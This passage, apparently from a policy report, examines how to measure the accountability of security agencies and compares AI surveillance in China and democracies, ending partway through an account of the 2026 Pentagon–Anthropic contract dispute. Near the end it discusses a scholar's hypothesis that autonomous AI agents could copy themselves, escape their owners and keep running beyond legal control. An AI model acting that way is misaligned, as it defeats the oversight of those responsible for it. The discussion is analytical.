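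4. They combine the indicators into a score for each question, then for each area and for the country. The published area and country scores match simple averages.

Transparency International's *United Kingdom GDI 2020 Scorecard* (2021) and Transparency International's *China GDI 2020 Scorecard* (2021) include these scores, where higher is better:

| Question | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|
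| Legislative scrutiny of defence | 75 | 8 |
| Defence committee | 83 | 0 |
| Oversight of intelligence services | 75 | 0 |
| Recruitment to intelligence services | 92 | 0 |
| External audit | 88 | 0 |
| Internal audit | 38 | 42 |
| Whole political area | 84 | 22 |

China scores slightly higher than Britain on internal audit and zero on external audit. We should expect this if a dictatorship has some accountability to its ruler and almost none to the public. An internal auditor helps the leadership find out who is stealing from it, while an external auditor could report its findings to people outside the leadership.

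The GDI is mainly about corruption and includes oversight as a safeguard against it. An agency could be free of bribery and still run secret prisons on a president's orders. Intelligence oversight also carries very little weight. It is one of 23 scored questions in Britain's political area, which makes up a fifth of the overall score. If Britain's mark for intelligence oversight dropped from 75 to 0, its overall score would fall from 76 to about 75.

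These scores are also several years old. Transparency International is releasing the 2025 edition, which will cover about 60 countries, in stages. *High stakes and weak safeguards* (Clamadieu, Ofori-Mensah and colleagues, 2026) analyses the first group, 17 countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

### V-Dem's ratings of legislatures and courts

V-Dem, the project that sorts countries into the four regime types, relies on experts' judgement. In one question, it asks them how likely the legislature would be to investigate and reach an unfavourable conclusion if the government were doing something unconstitutional, illegal or unethical. Experts choose one of five answers, from extremely unlikely to nearly certain. A similar question covers other bodies, such as auditors, prosecutors and ombudsmen.

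V-Dem combines these two ratings with two others into an index of legislative constraints. The other two cover whether the legislature questions officials in practice and whether opposition parties can use it to oversee the government. A separate index of judicial constraints covers whether the courts are independent and whether the government obeys the courts and the constitution.

Typically, five or more experts rate each indicator, according to V-Dem. Averaging their answers would be misleading, because one expert's "likely" may be another's "nearly certain". V-Dem's statistical model therefore assumes that each country has a true level, *z*, that nobody can observe directly. Each expert forms an impression of it:

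impression = *z* + error

An expert gives the country a 3 if their impression falls between their personal cut-offs for a 3 and a 4. The model estimates the cut-offs, each expert's reliability and *z* together, which is possible partly because some experts rate several countries and some rate the same invented countries. It gives less weight to answers from erratic experts and produces a best estimate with a range around it. On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, the United States scored 0.57 in 2025, with a range of 0.51 to 0.62.

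The method adjusts well for experts who are strict, generous or careless. But the experts rate how the legislature behaves towards the executive as a whole, so a parliament that constantly investigates the health ministry and never the intelligence service could still score well.

*Constraining Governments* uses V-Dem's data to build separate indices of accountability to voters, to institutions such as courts and legislatures, and to the press and civil society. Separate indices help because a country may have strong newspapers and a weak parliament. But all three measure the accountability of the government as a whole, not of its security agencies in particular.

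### Colaresi's measure of national security oversight

Michael Colaresi, a political scientist, built a measure specifically for national security secrecy and explained the reasoning behind it in *Democracy Declassified* (2014). Democracies need secrets to surprise or deceive an enemy. But if citizens can never check what their government does with those secrets, they have little reason to trust it or pay for its policies. He thinks the solution is retrospective oversight, in which a government can keep secrets now but knows that others can examine them later.

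Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, looked for three things in each democracy: freedom of information laws that cover national security, the legislature's oversight powers, and press freedom. He then tested whether they helped democracies win international disputes. His statistical method, known as a Bradley-Terry model, treats each dispute as a contest between two sides with hidden abilities *a* and *b*:

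chance that the first side wins = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Under this method, two sides of equal ability each have an even chance of winning. If, hypothetically, better institutions doubled one side's ability, its chance would rise to two thirds. Colaresi found that democracies with strong oversight were more likely to win than democracies without it, and were also expected to inflict more casualties on the enemy.

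This is evidence against the common claim that oversight makes a democracy weaker. It is less reassuring for foreigners, since the countries with the best oversight seem to be more dangerous opponents. The finding is a correlation, and countries with good freedom of information laws may have other advantages in a dispute. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018) notes that nobody had yet tested a part of the argument, that democracies with strong oversight are better at keeping current operations secret. It uses data on secret military mobilisations to examine this.

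Colaresi wrote on the political science site Good Authority in December 2014 that the United States had led the democratic world in oversight of military and intelligence agencies by 1975 but had slipped towards the middle by 2005. He thought the country had kept an outdated system while others found better ones. Norway, for example, set up a committee of experts with the highest security clearance after an inquiry found abuses by its intelligence services. The committee reports to parliament and can publish information.

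Colaresi excludes overseers inside the executive. Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014) objects that this leaves out inspectors general, whose powers had grown over the same period. It adds that extra overseers can make oversight worse, because each may leave the demanding work to the others. President Trump's dismissals of inspectors general in 2025 somewhat support Colaresi's choice to exclude them. Hernes, who once headed Norway's oversight committee, notes that such committees rarely examine foreign policy and mostly deal with surveillance of a state's own citizens. A high score may therefore be poor evidence of how well weapons meant for use abroad are controlled.

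### Legal checklists

Lawyers have taken the simpler approach of listing what a good intelligence law should contain. *Making Intelligence Accountable* (2005), by Hans Born and Ian Leigh, sets standards for four levels of control: inside the agency, by ministers, by parliament, and by outside bodies such as courts and auditors. It recommends, for example, that the members of parliament's oversight committee should be appointed by parliament rather than the government.

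In 2010 Martin Scheinin, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, compiled 35 good practices for intelligence agencies and their oversight. Among them are:

- At least one civilian oversight body is independent of both the agencies and the executive.
- Oversight bodies can start their own investigations and have full access to information, officials and premises.
- Staff who report wrongdoing have legal protection.
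- Oversight bodies can examine what an agency shares with foreign services.

Someone who applies the list reads a country's laws and notes which items they meet. There is no official score. The method takes few resources, and anyone can check the answers, unlike expert ratings. It also shows where two apparently similar bodies differ. The *Brief overview of intelligence and security oversight bodies in certain countries*, by Norway's EOS Committee, describes a Swedish commission that oversees the police and the domestic security service, including their use of secret surveillance, which is a narrower mandate than "intelligence oversight" might suggest.

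A measure of accountability depends partly on who answers its questions. For a study of military intelligence, DCAF (2021), a Geneva-based centre that advises on the governance of security agencies, drew on a survey of national delegations to NATO's parliamentary assembly. Members of parliament know the procedures well, but they were describing their own work and had an obvious reason to describe it favourably.

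### Powers on paper and powers in use

The main weakness of a checklist is that it includes powers an oversight body may never use. Under China's constitution, the National People's Congress has the power to elect and remove the chair of the Central Military Commission, who commands the armed forces. Formally, this is more control over a commander than many parliaments have. In practice, the congress approves what the Communist Party leadership has already decided, and it has never voted down a government bill.

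Britain is a less extreme example. In October 2019, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent a report on Russian interference to the prime minister, who has to clear its reports for publication. He cleared it only after the general election that December. Parliament then went without a committee for months, and the report came out only in July 2020. That month the government wanted Chris Grayling to chair the new committee, but the members elected Julian Lewis. The governing party promptly expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group. The committee had the same legal powers throughout, but the government could delay its work and tried to choose its chair.

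*Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (The Strategy Bridge, 2023) compared democracies and reached a related conclusion. It found wide variation among British-style parliaments, among other European parliaments and among presidential systems, rather than the expected differences between these groups. The important factors were how many oversight bodies a legislature had, what those bodies concentrated on, and how far the executive controlled them. Many democracies had no separate defence committee, and in some the defence committee also handled foreign affairs.

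V-Dem's ratings are better suited to this problem because experts judge what would happen in practice. Nord and colleagues report that the US score for legislative constraints fell by about a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over 100 years. Congress kept its formal powers that year, so a legal checklist would have shown hardly any change. The GDI has indicators for both law and practice, but it averages them, so a high score for law can offset a low score for practice.

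### Combining several scores into one

The way a measure combines its parts can matter as much as the parts themselves. Suppose an agency gets these marks, on a scale from 0 to 1, for five components of control:

- rules on who can authorise use: 0.9
- training: 0.9
- financial audit: 0.8
- courts: 0.7
- access for outside overseers: 0.1

The five components average 0.68, but the weakest is 0.1 and their product is about 0.05. An official could truthfully quote either the average or the product, depending on the impression she wanted to give.

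The right way to combine the marks depends on how the safeguards work together. Suppose each mark is the independent chance that a safeguard works. If any one safeguard could prevent a disaster on its own, a weak one would do little harm, and all five would fail together only about once in 1,850 attempts. But if every safeguard has to work, the chance of success is the product of the marks, roughly one in 20. Averaging makes sense when doing well in one area can compensate for doing badly in another, as with the quality of a ministry's paperwork, but it fits neither of these cases.

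Accountability is mostly a chain in which each step depends on the one before. A court cannot punish conduct that nobody has discovered, however independent its judges are. For a technology where one failure could cause serious harm, the lowest component score is therefore the most useful single measure. Multiplying the scores would be better if they were real probabilities, but they are usually experts' ratings. Multiplication also gives longer questionnaires lower results, since ten components scored at 0.9 multiply to only 0.35. If the lowest score is used, one mistaken rating can determine the result, so assessors should check that score with particular care.

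Real scores show how much an average can hide. These area scores come from Transparency International's *Government Defence Integrity Index 2020*:

| Country | Overall score | Lowest area score |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 85 | 71 |
| United Kingdom | 76 | 53 |
| Germany | 70 | 33 |
| Taiwan | 70 | 48 |
| Switzerland | 68 | 28 |
| Latvia | 67 | 8 |

In each of these countries, the lowest score is for military operations, which covers safeguards against corruption when forces deploy. Latvia ranks ninth in the world overall, ahead of Sweden and Australia, but scores 8 for military operations. Germany and Taiwan have the same average score, but Taiwan's lowest score is considerably higher than Germany's.

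V-Dem uses a compromise for its Liberal Democracy Index. With *E* for the quality of elections (after a mathematical adjustment) and *L* for the average of legislative constraints, judicial constraints and civil liberties, the formula is:

index = 0.25*E* + 0.25*L* + 0.5*EL*

A country with perfect elections and no checks on the executive would score 0.25, half of what a simple average would give. But V-Dem calculates *L* itself as an average, so strong courts can partly offset a weak legislature.

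### Whether scores fall before the public learns of abuses

Scores on a good measure of accountability should be low or falling while an agency is misbehaving, before journalists find out, but existing measures have a poor record of giving such warning.

Transparency International (2013) published the first edition of its defence index in January 2013, a little over four months before Edward Snowden's disclosures. The index placed Germany and only one other country in the top band, and the United States and Britain in the second. At the time, the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, and German intelligence was searching communications for the NSA's targets. The index was about corruption, and neither practice involved bribery, but anyone who used it as a general guide to whether these agencies were under control would have been misled.

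The United States fell in Colaresi's ranking before the disclosures, but this was because other countries had built better institutions. His measure would not have reflected the decision to start collecting telephone records in 2001, since the laws and committees it covers stayed the same. It can usefully show that a country is poorly equipped to find abuses, but not whether any are taking place.

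Vague ratings are harder still to test. An article in E-International Relations, by the editors of a book on intelligence in ten countries, reports that judicial oversight was rated "medium", meaning it had some relevance, in the United States and two other countries, and "low" in the other seven. The article says the American rating held up in the debate over the NSA's telephone records. One federal judge called the programme "almost Orwellian", and another upheld it soon afterwards. But almost any outcome would have fitted a category that loose. Both judges also ruled after Snowden had made the programme public, so the rulings were little evidence that courts could discover abuses themselves.

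The same test is hard to run on V-Dem's current figures because, according to Nord and colleagues, V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year and corrects earlier scores. A fall that now appears in 2002 may partly reflect what experts learned a decade later. To find out whether the experts saw a problem coming, a researcher would have to compare the editions V-Dem published at the time.

V-Dem's ratings changed quickly in response to events in the United States in 2025. The indicators that fell most included the legislature's willingness to investigate the executive and oversight of the executive by other bodies. President Trump had openly removed overseers outside the legislature. Expert ratings seem able to detect the public dismantling of oversight within a year, but much less able to detect abuses that an agency conceals.

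Secrecy makes accountability hard to measure. Outside experts mostly work from the public record, in which an honest agency and one that hides its misconduct well may look the same. If outsiders have a one in ten chance each year of exposing an abusive agency, it has a 59% chance of going five years without being exposed. An observer who began by thinking abuse as likely as not should therefore still put the chance of abuse at about 37% after five years without a scandal, assuming that honest agencies never produce one.

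Asking more experts reduces only the errors they don't share. If their errors are independent, the average of nine opinions is about three times as precise as one. But if all nine have read the same newspapers and none has seen the secret files, they make the same mistake, and averaging doesn't remove it. V-Dem's model can then produce a narrow uncertainty range around the wrong number.

Openness can also make a country look worse. Americans know about the CIA's letter-opening because the Senate investigated and published its findings, while a country that never investigates its agencies publishes no such evidence of abuse. Missing information can distort an average too. The Chinese scorecard marks the question on military involvement in natural resources "NEI", apparently for "not enough information". China's score for the political area matches an average that leaves the question out, although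 the lack of information may itself be a sign of poor accountability.

### How quickly a country's regime type can change

Nord and colleagues classify China as a closed autocracy and the United States as an electoral democracy, a new classification for the United States. Between 2024 and 2025, the American score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 to 0.57, and the country's rank fell from 20th to 51st among 179 countries. China's score is among the lowest.

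V-Dem counts only 36 larger one-year falls among 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789. The largest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded. The American score for electoral democracy fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74, partly because experts rate the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 figures still reflect the 2024 election.

The United States changed class because it no longer met V-Dem's cut-off for a liberal democracy. Among other conditions, a country must score above 0.8 on the component for checks and liberties, which is *L* in the formula above. Calculated from the published scores, *L* for the United States was about 0.89 in 2024 and 0.74 in 2025.

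Other countries have changed class quickly, sometimes more than once:

- Mauritius, long one of Africa's most stable democracies, became an electoral autocracy in 2023. After a change of government at the 2024 election, it was an electoral democracy again in 2025.
- Zambia was an electoral autocracy by 2013 and a democracy again by 2022. By 2025 it had slipped back into autocracy.
- Benin elected a president in a relatively free and fair vote in 2016. Its democracy had broken down by 2019.

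Mauritius in 2023 and Zambia in 2025 were both close to the line between autocracy and democracy, where a small error can change how a country is classified. Nord and colleagues identify 21 countries in this position in 2025. Allowing for this uncertainty, they put the number of democracies between 74 and 95.

Some political scientists also doubt that democracy is declining as much as expert ratings suggest. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective evidence, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers disputed this, arguing that objective indicators miss subtler attacks on democracy. According to V-Dem's statement on its 2025 data, most countries were about as democratic in 2025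 as in 2015.

So rapid change is unusual, but a dangerous programme can last long enough for it to happen. The American and Soviet biological weapons programmes each ran for more than two decades, and the NSA's collection of telephone records lasted almost 14 years. A government may take control of a technology as a liberal democracy and still have the same files, staff and equipment after it stops being one. The published classification is also late. V-Dem's scores describe countries as of December 31 and come out the following March, so a rule that relied on them would have treated the United States as a liberal democracy throughout 2025.

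A sensible rule would therefore need regular reassessment and some way to take the technology back or shut it down if the holder no longer qualified. Taking it back or shutting it down is much harder than reassessing the holder, because few outsiders could force a nuclear-armed state to hand over anything, and copying an AI model or a pathogen takes little time.

### Questions for an agency that uses advanced AI

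None of these instruments measures the accountability of an agency's use of AI. The questions below apply them to AI, but the questions are not an established index, and nobody has tested whether the answers predict good conduct. An overseer could answer each one from something observable, so the answers depend less on an agency's reputation.

1. Which uses of the system does a public law allow, and does anyone outside the executive have to approve the most serious ones?
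2. Can overseers inspect the system's logs and test results directly, or do they see only the agency's summaries?
3. Who can appoint, dismiss or cut the budget of the overseers?
4. How many times in the past year did overseers refuse a request, start an investigation on their own initiative or publish a critical finding?
5. How long did it take overseers, and then the public, to learn of the last known violation?
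6. Has anyone suspended the system, or has any official lost a job or access to it, because of a violation?
7. Has anyone outside the agency checked whether the system works well enough to justify its cost and its intrusion into people's lives?

American and British oversight bodies already evaluate surveillance technology, including its effectiveness, cost and proportionality. *Plots, murders, and money* (Cayford, Pieters and Hijzen, 2018) examines how they do this.

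A high number of refusals in question 4 could mean that overseers are strict or that the agency makes many bad requests, and someone would have to read a sample of the cases to tell which. Some answers will be legitimately secret, and a court or committee with access could give those on the agency's behalf. If nobody outside the agency can answer a question, that question should get the lowest mark rather than be left out of the score.

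## AI surveillance in China and in democracies

Police in China, the United States and Britain all use AI to find particular people among large numbers of faces or cars. Some of these systems work similarly, so comparing them can help show whether the same technology has different effects under different regimes. Surveillance also has a longer record than most other government uses of AI, and that record includes some statistical evidence.

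### Who controls security AI in China

The Chinese armed forces answer to the Communist Party. Xi Jinping, the party's leader, commands them as chair of the Central Military Commission. Since 2018 the commission has also had sole command of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that deals with riots. Ordinary police officers work for the Ministry of Public Security, but party committees at every level of government supervise them, as well as the prosecutors and the courts.

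China has no independent court or legislature that can refuse the police a new AI system. In 2017 China's top judge, Zhou Qiang, told courts to resist "erroneous" Western ideas such as judicial independence. The National People's Congress is also unlikely to object.

Chinese companies that build the technology are legally required to help the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police technical help. Huawei, which sells surveillance systems in many countries, denies that such laws could force it to spy abroad. But a company that thought a request was unlawful would have to persuade the agency or a court that the party supervises. American companies also have to hand over data, for example under Section 702, but they can resist more openly. In 2016 Apple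 fought a court order to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in.

Chinese courts sometimes protect people from businesses. Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a safari park in Hangzhou that wanted to scan visitors' faces, and in 2020 a court ordered the park to delete his facial data. No Chinese court is known to have stopped the police from using facial recognition. The police are accountable to the party for how they use it, and hardly at all to the public.

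### Whether facial recognition reduces protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure what the Chinese state gains from this technology. The study combined three sets of data:

- 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of action in China between 2014 and 2020, from a database of news reports.
- Nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 28,000 of them were contracts between facial-recognition companies and the police or other security bodies. One, from a police department in Heilongjiang province, called for a system that covered at least 30 million people.
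- The new software that 7,837 facial-recognition companies had registered with the government.

Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the figures typically vary), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else could explain both increases. For example, fast-growing cities could have both more protests and more money for technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest predicted from the local weather, which affects whether people gather but has little to do with police budgets. The effect was larger with this method, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

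It was harder to test whether the purchases worked. Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make the technology seem to cause protests. The study instead asked whether weather that usually brings unrest had less effect in areas where the police already owned more AI. In its basic version, the result was:

effect of the weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *A*

Here *A* is the amount of AI that local police had already bought, in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is 0.92 in an area with an average amount and 0.69 in an area with one standard deviation more, a reduction of about a quarter. Where police had bought high-resolution cameras along with the AI, the reduction was more than half. Cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference.

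The estimate's 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. The police also chose where to buy AI, and areas that bought a lot may have tightened control in other ways that reduced unrest. This explanation is less likely because AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies had no clear effect on unrest, and neither did a history of past protests. Facial recognition probably helped the police prevent some protests, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

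The companies benefited as well. Within two years of its first police contract from an area with recent unrest, a typical company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of nearly half. Some of these were for ordinary commercial customers. Companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A likely reason is that police contracts gave them access to government data, such as street video, for training their algorithms.

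Economists have often argued that dictatorships discourage innovation because inventors fear that the ruler will take what they build. In this industry, spending on repression seems to have funded innovation, which then made repression easier. Democracies can also drive innovation through security spending, and Beraja and colleagues give the example of the Pentagon research agency whose work led to the internet. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Their data come only from China, so they cannot show what effect the same cameras would have had in a democracy.

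### Who buys surveillance AI abroad

Exports allow that comparison because many kinds of government buy the same products. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same economists, covers 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

China might sell more surveillance AI to autocracies because it trades with them more in general. To allow for this, the study compared surveillance AI with trade in other advanced products, such as robots. Relative to those products, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The margin of error is wide, but China showed no such bias in any other advanced technology, and allowing for Chinese aid hardly changed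 the result. American exports of surveillance AI showed no bias in either direction. American companies did still deal with autocracies, and the study reproduces a press release about a sale to Kuwait.

Autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest, and their elections tended to become less fair around the same time. Mature democracies did not buy more in years of unrest, and their elections did not become less fair when they imported the technology. This is some of the best evidence that a country's political system matters more than the equipment.

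The cameras may not have caused the democratic decline the study found, because a government that was already becoming more repressive might both buy cameras and rig elections. The study also judged decline mainly by elections, for example whether the opposition could run and whether voting was peaceful, so police could use facial recognition to follow journalists for years without affecting the measure. Its data come from company announcements and news reports, so they omit secret deals.

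### Six systems from Amsterdam to Xinjiang

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) looked more closely at how governments run such systems. It followed six of them through ten stages, from the idea and its public justification to testing, launch and oversight. Most of its sources date from before September 2025. The regime types below come from the study and predate V-Dem's reclassification of the United States.

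| System | Country and regime type | Purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, liberal democracy | Recording number plates | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, electoral democracy | Finding suspects in public places | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, liberal democracy | Flagging possible welfare fraud | Amsterdam abandoned it |
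| Lavender | Israel, electoral democracy | Recommending military targets in Gaza | Reportedly out of use, but unconfirmed |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | China, closed autocracy | Identifying supposed security threats in Xinjiang | Expanding |
| Sfera | Russia, electoral autocracy | Taking metro fares by facial recognition | Expanding |

At each stage, Sania and colleagues looked for features that could support authoritarian practices, such as weakening accountability or punishing people before they have done anything. They had expected these features to differ a great deal between regimes. Instead, they found some of them almost everywhere:

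- Police connected information from many sources, including records that officials had collected for other purposes. Moscow presented Sfera as a convenient way to pay, but in 2022 the system led to the detention of 141 people for taking part in protests. Police also arrested past protesters just before public holidays, when no protest had begun.
- Laws left gaps. Russia's law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services. Britain has no specific law on facial recognition, so police have wide discretion over when to use the vans.
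- Staff ignored safeguards. The Israeli military says that analysts check every target that Lavender recommends against international law. According to press investigations, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although the system was wrong about 10% of the time.
- Some systems treated groups differently. Software connected to Xinjiang's cameras was designed to recognise Uyghurs, the region's largest Muslim minority. In tests, SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch citizens.

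The study also concluded that centralised systems often escape formal oversight, particularly when military or security institutions run them. Lavender is the clearest example in a democracy. Many organisations share responsibility for fragmented systems such as Flock's, which creates what Bovens calls the problem of many hands.

On this evidence, being a democracy does not prevent a country from building a surveillance system that invites abuse. But six cases cannot show that regime type makes no difference, and the study left features that might prevent abuse for future research. Its results suggest that some of those features matter. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, found it biased and less effective than the existing process, and abandoned it. Independent evaluators also examined the British vans. Much less information was available about any oversight of the Chinese, Russian and Israeli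 systems.

### Flock Safety and the IJOP

Flock's cameras and the IJOP both let local police search data from many places, so they make a useful pair for the four questions.

Police generally don't need a judge's approval each time they use either system. An American officer with access to Flock looks up a number plate and enters a reason. The cameras may belong to a city, a business or a homeowners' association, and their owners can share the data with the police. Thousands of organisations therefore have the power to search, and many of them have had no legal training. In Xinjiang, the regional police built the IJOP for a security campaign that the party leadership had ordered. The platform combines data on people's movements, phones, health and electricity use, and officers can add religious activities such as giving money to a mosque. It then sends officers the names of people to investigate.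 According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to re-education camps.

Outsiders have learned about the two systems in different ways. Flock logs searches, and reporters can often get these logs from local governments through public records laws. However, Sania and colleagues found that officers often give reasons so vague that an audit reveals little, and that Flock cannot detect abuse. Most public knowledge of the IJOP comes from leaks, from people who fled, and from Human Rights Watch, which reverse engineered a copy of the police app in 2019. Because of this work, the public knows more about the IJOP's technical design than about Flock's, which the company keeps confidential.

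The biggest difference between the American and Chinese systems is who can stop them. An American city can cancel its contract with Flock, as Evanston, Illinois, did in August 2025 after state officials found that the company had given federal border agents access to Illinois data. States can also restrict by law how the data is used. These powers are limited, because a city controls only its own cameras and federal agencies have got around state laws by informally asking local officers for information. In Xinjiang, only the Communist Party can stop the IJOP. The UN human rights office said in 2022 that China's treatment of the Uyghurs might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected the report, and no official is known to have lost a post for running the IJOP.

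Control over surveillance also fails differently in democracies and in China. In 2022 prosecutors in Kansas charged a police lieutenant who had used Flock to follow his estranged wife, and he pleaded guilty. In May 2025 reporters revealed that a Texas sheriff's office had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. In both cases officers used the system in ways the public had not agreed to, and other people could object. In Xinjiang, the detentions were the purpose of the campaign. The police did what the party intended, and no one had control over the party.

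The technology does not explain this difference. Sania and colleagues report that the IJOP used advanced image recognition to collect data but fairly simple rules to decide whom to detain. Hundreds of thousands of people were sent to the camps because the leadership wanted them there and no institution could object.

### China's AI rules

China regulates some AI more strictly than many democracies do. One explanation is that the Communist Party fears losing control. A government that cannot tolerate independent newspapers may be just as unwilling to let companies release AI whose behavior it cannot predict, and that reluctance could also make it more cautious about dangerous systems.

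The rules give this argument some support. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to make sure that its output reflects "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, they must also submit it to a security assessment. Several newer rules go beyond political content:

- Since June 2025, a business that uses facial recognition to check people's identity generally has to offer another method as well. It may not put the cameras in hotel rooms, changing rooms or toilets, and it must register with regulators if it stores the faces of 100,000 people or more.
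- Since September 2025, companies have had to label text, images, sound and video that AI has produced.
- An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, promises closer monitoring of AI risks. It also places work on cybersecurity under the party's leadership.

Some of these rules give people stronger protection from companies than most Americans have, but they do much less to protect people from the state. The 2023 rules do not cover AI that an organisation develops and uses without offering it to the public. The facial-recognition rules allow cameras in public places where public security requires them, and they do not make the police get court approval first.

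Democracies leave a similar gap in their AI rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to military, defence or national security uses (Veitch, 2025, *Algorithmic A-Legality*). But national courts and parliaments still oversee European agencies and have sometimes limited them, as Germany's Constitutional Court did in 2020. China has no comparable oversight outside its AI rules.

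Fear of losing control could still make the party careful with very capable AI, which would be an advantage because a mistake with such a system might harm everyone. However, strict rules for the public are weak evidence of how safely a state handles its own secret projects. For example, the Soviet Union restricted its citizens' access to photocopiers, but it also let anthrax escape from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk.

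### Whether autonomous AI would weaken a dictatorship

Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. He is thinking of systems that act on their own, rather than cameras that report to a police officer. His argument starts from the fact that these states depend heavily on their security agencies. Those agencies control people through threats and loyalty, and he thinks neither will work on an AI agent:

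- An agent has no fear of prison, so the state cannot deter it. It can also copy itself or move to another country much faster than a person could.
- It has no real loyalty to the party or the nation, and can only imitate it.
- If AI replaces many workers, the state will have to deal with large numbers of people who have lost their jobs. A regime that justifies its rule by economic growth would find this especially dangerous.

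Veitch thinks the laws of democracies will fail too, so he does not conclude that democracies should take charge instead. In his view, law works by telling people what they ought to do and punishing them if they disobey, and this would not work on an autonomous AI.

The comparison with a horse also suggests an answer. The law cannot punish a horse, but it can make the owner pay for the damage and build a fence. Governments can make the same demands of the people who train AI agents and the companies that run the computers. This would fail only if an agent could escape its owners and keep itself running. Veitch assumes that this will become possible but does not show how likely it is.

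His point about loyalty depends on another uncertain assumption, that nobody will learn to make these systems obey reliably. If that is true, a dictator who replaced his police with AI would be taking a great risk. But if someone does learn how, he would have a police force that always followed orders, which no ruler has ever had. In August 1991 Soviet commanders could judge who was likely to win and decide not to help the plotters. An AI force that always obeyed would not make that choice, so the ruler would no longer need to keep his officers content.

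The evidence so far is of little help in judging Veitch's prediction. Facial recognition appears to have strengthened China's government, which does not support the prediction, but it performs a single task when a police officer uses it, while Veitch is writing about AI that makes its own decisions.

### Surveillance as evidence about more capable AI

Existing surveillance systems are a limited guide to who should hold AGI, because they still need many people. A camera can identify a protester, but an officer has to make the arrest and someone has to guard the prison. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer staff in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of those they hired were desk workers. The change was small, but it suggests that AI can replace some of the people a state needs for repression, and more capable AI might replace far more.

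Surveillance also causes harm gradually, and governments can usually reverse a decision to use it. Amsterdam could test SlimmeCheck, review the results and decide against using it. Democracies are fairly good at correcting mistakes this way, but that would help much less with a technology whose first serious failure could be irreversible. These cases also provide little evidence about accidents, because most of the harm came from people using a system as they intended.

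These cases are better evidence about who is likely to suffer. The worst were in Xinjiang and Gaza, where the people under surveillance had no say over the government watching them. People who argue that China must not lead in AI can reasonably point to Xinjiang, but Gaza shows that foreigners have little protection from a democracy either. Superintelligence could affect people in every country, and most of them would be foreigners to whichever government controlled it.

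## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the AI task force led by the intelligence chief

Unlike the nuclear and biological weapons in the earlier cases, which governments owned, the most capable American AI models belong to private companies. The armed forces therefore have to buy access, and a supplier can refuse to sell for certain purposes. Anthropic did this with its model, Claude, in early 2026, and the government responded by trying to exclude the company from federal work. In October President Trump put his intelligence chief in charge of a new AI task force. Both episodes are evidence about who decides how the American state uses advanced AI, and whether Congress or the courts can check them.

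### From the 2025 contract to the February deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Three other American companies got contracts of the same size, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

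Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets on its own.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On January 9, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

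Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

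The government then moved quickly:

- At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline had passed, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.
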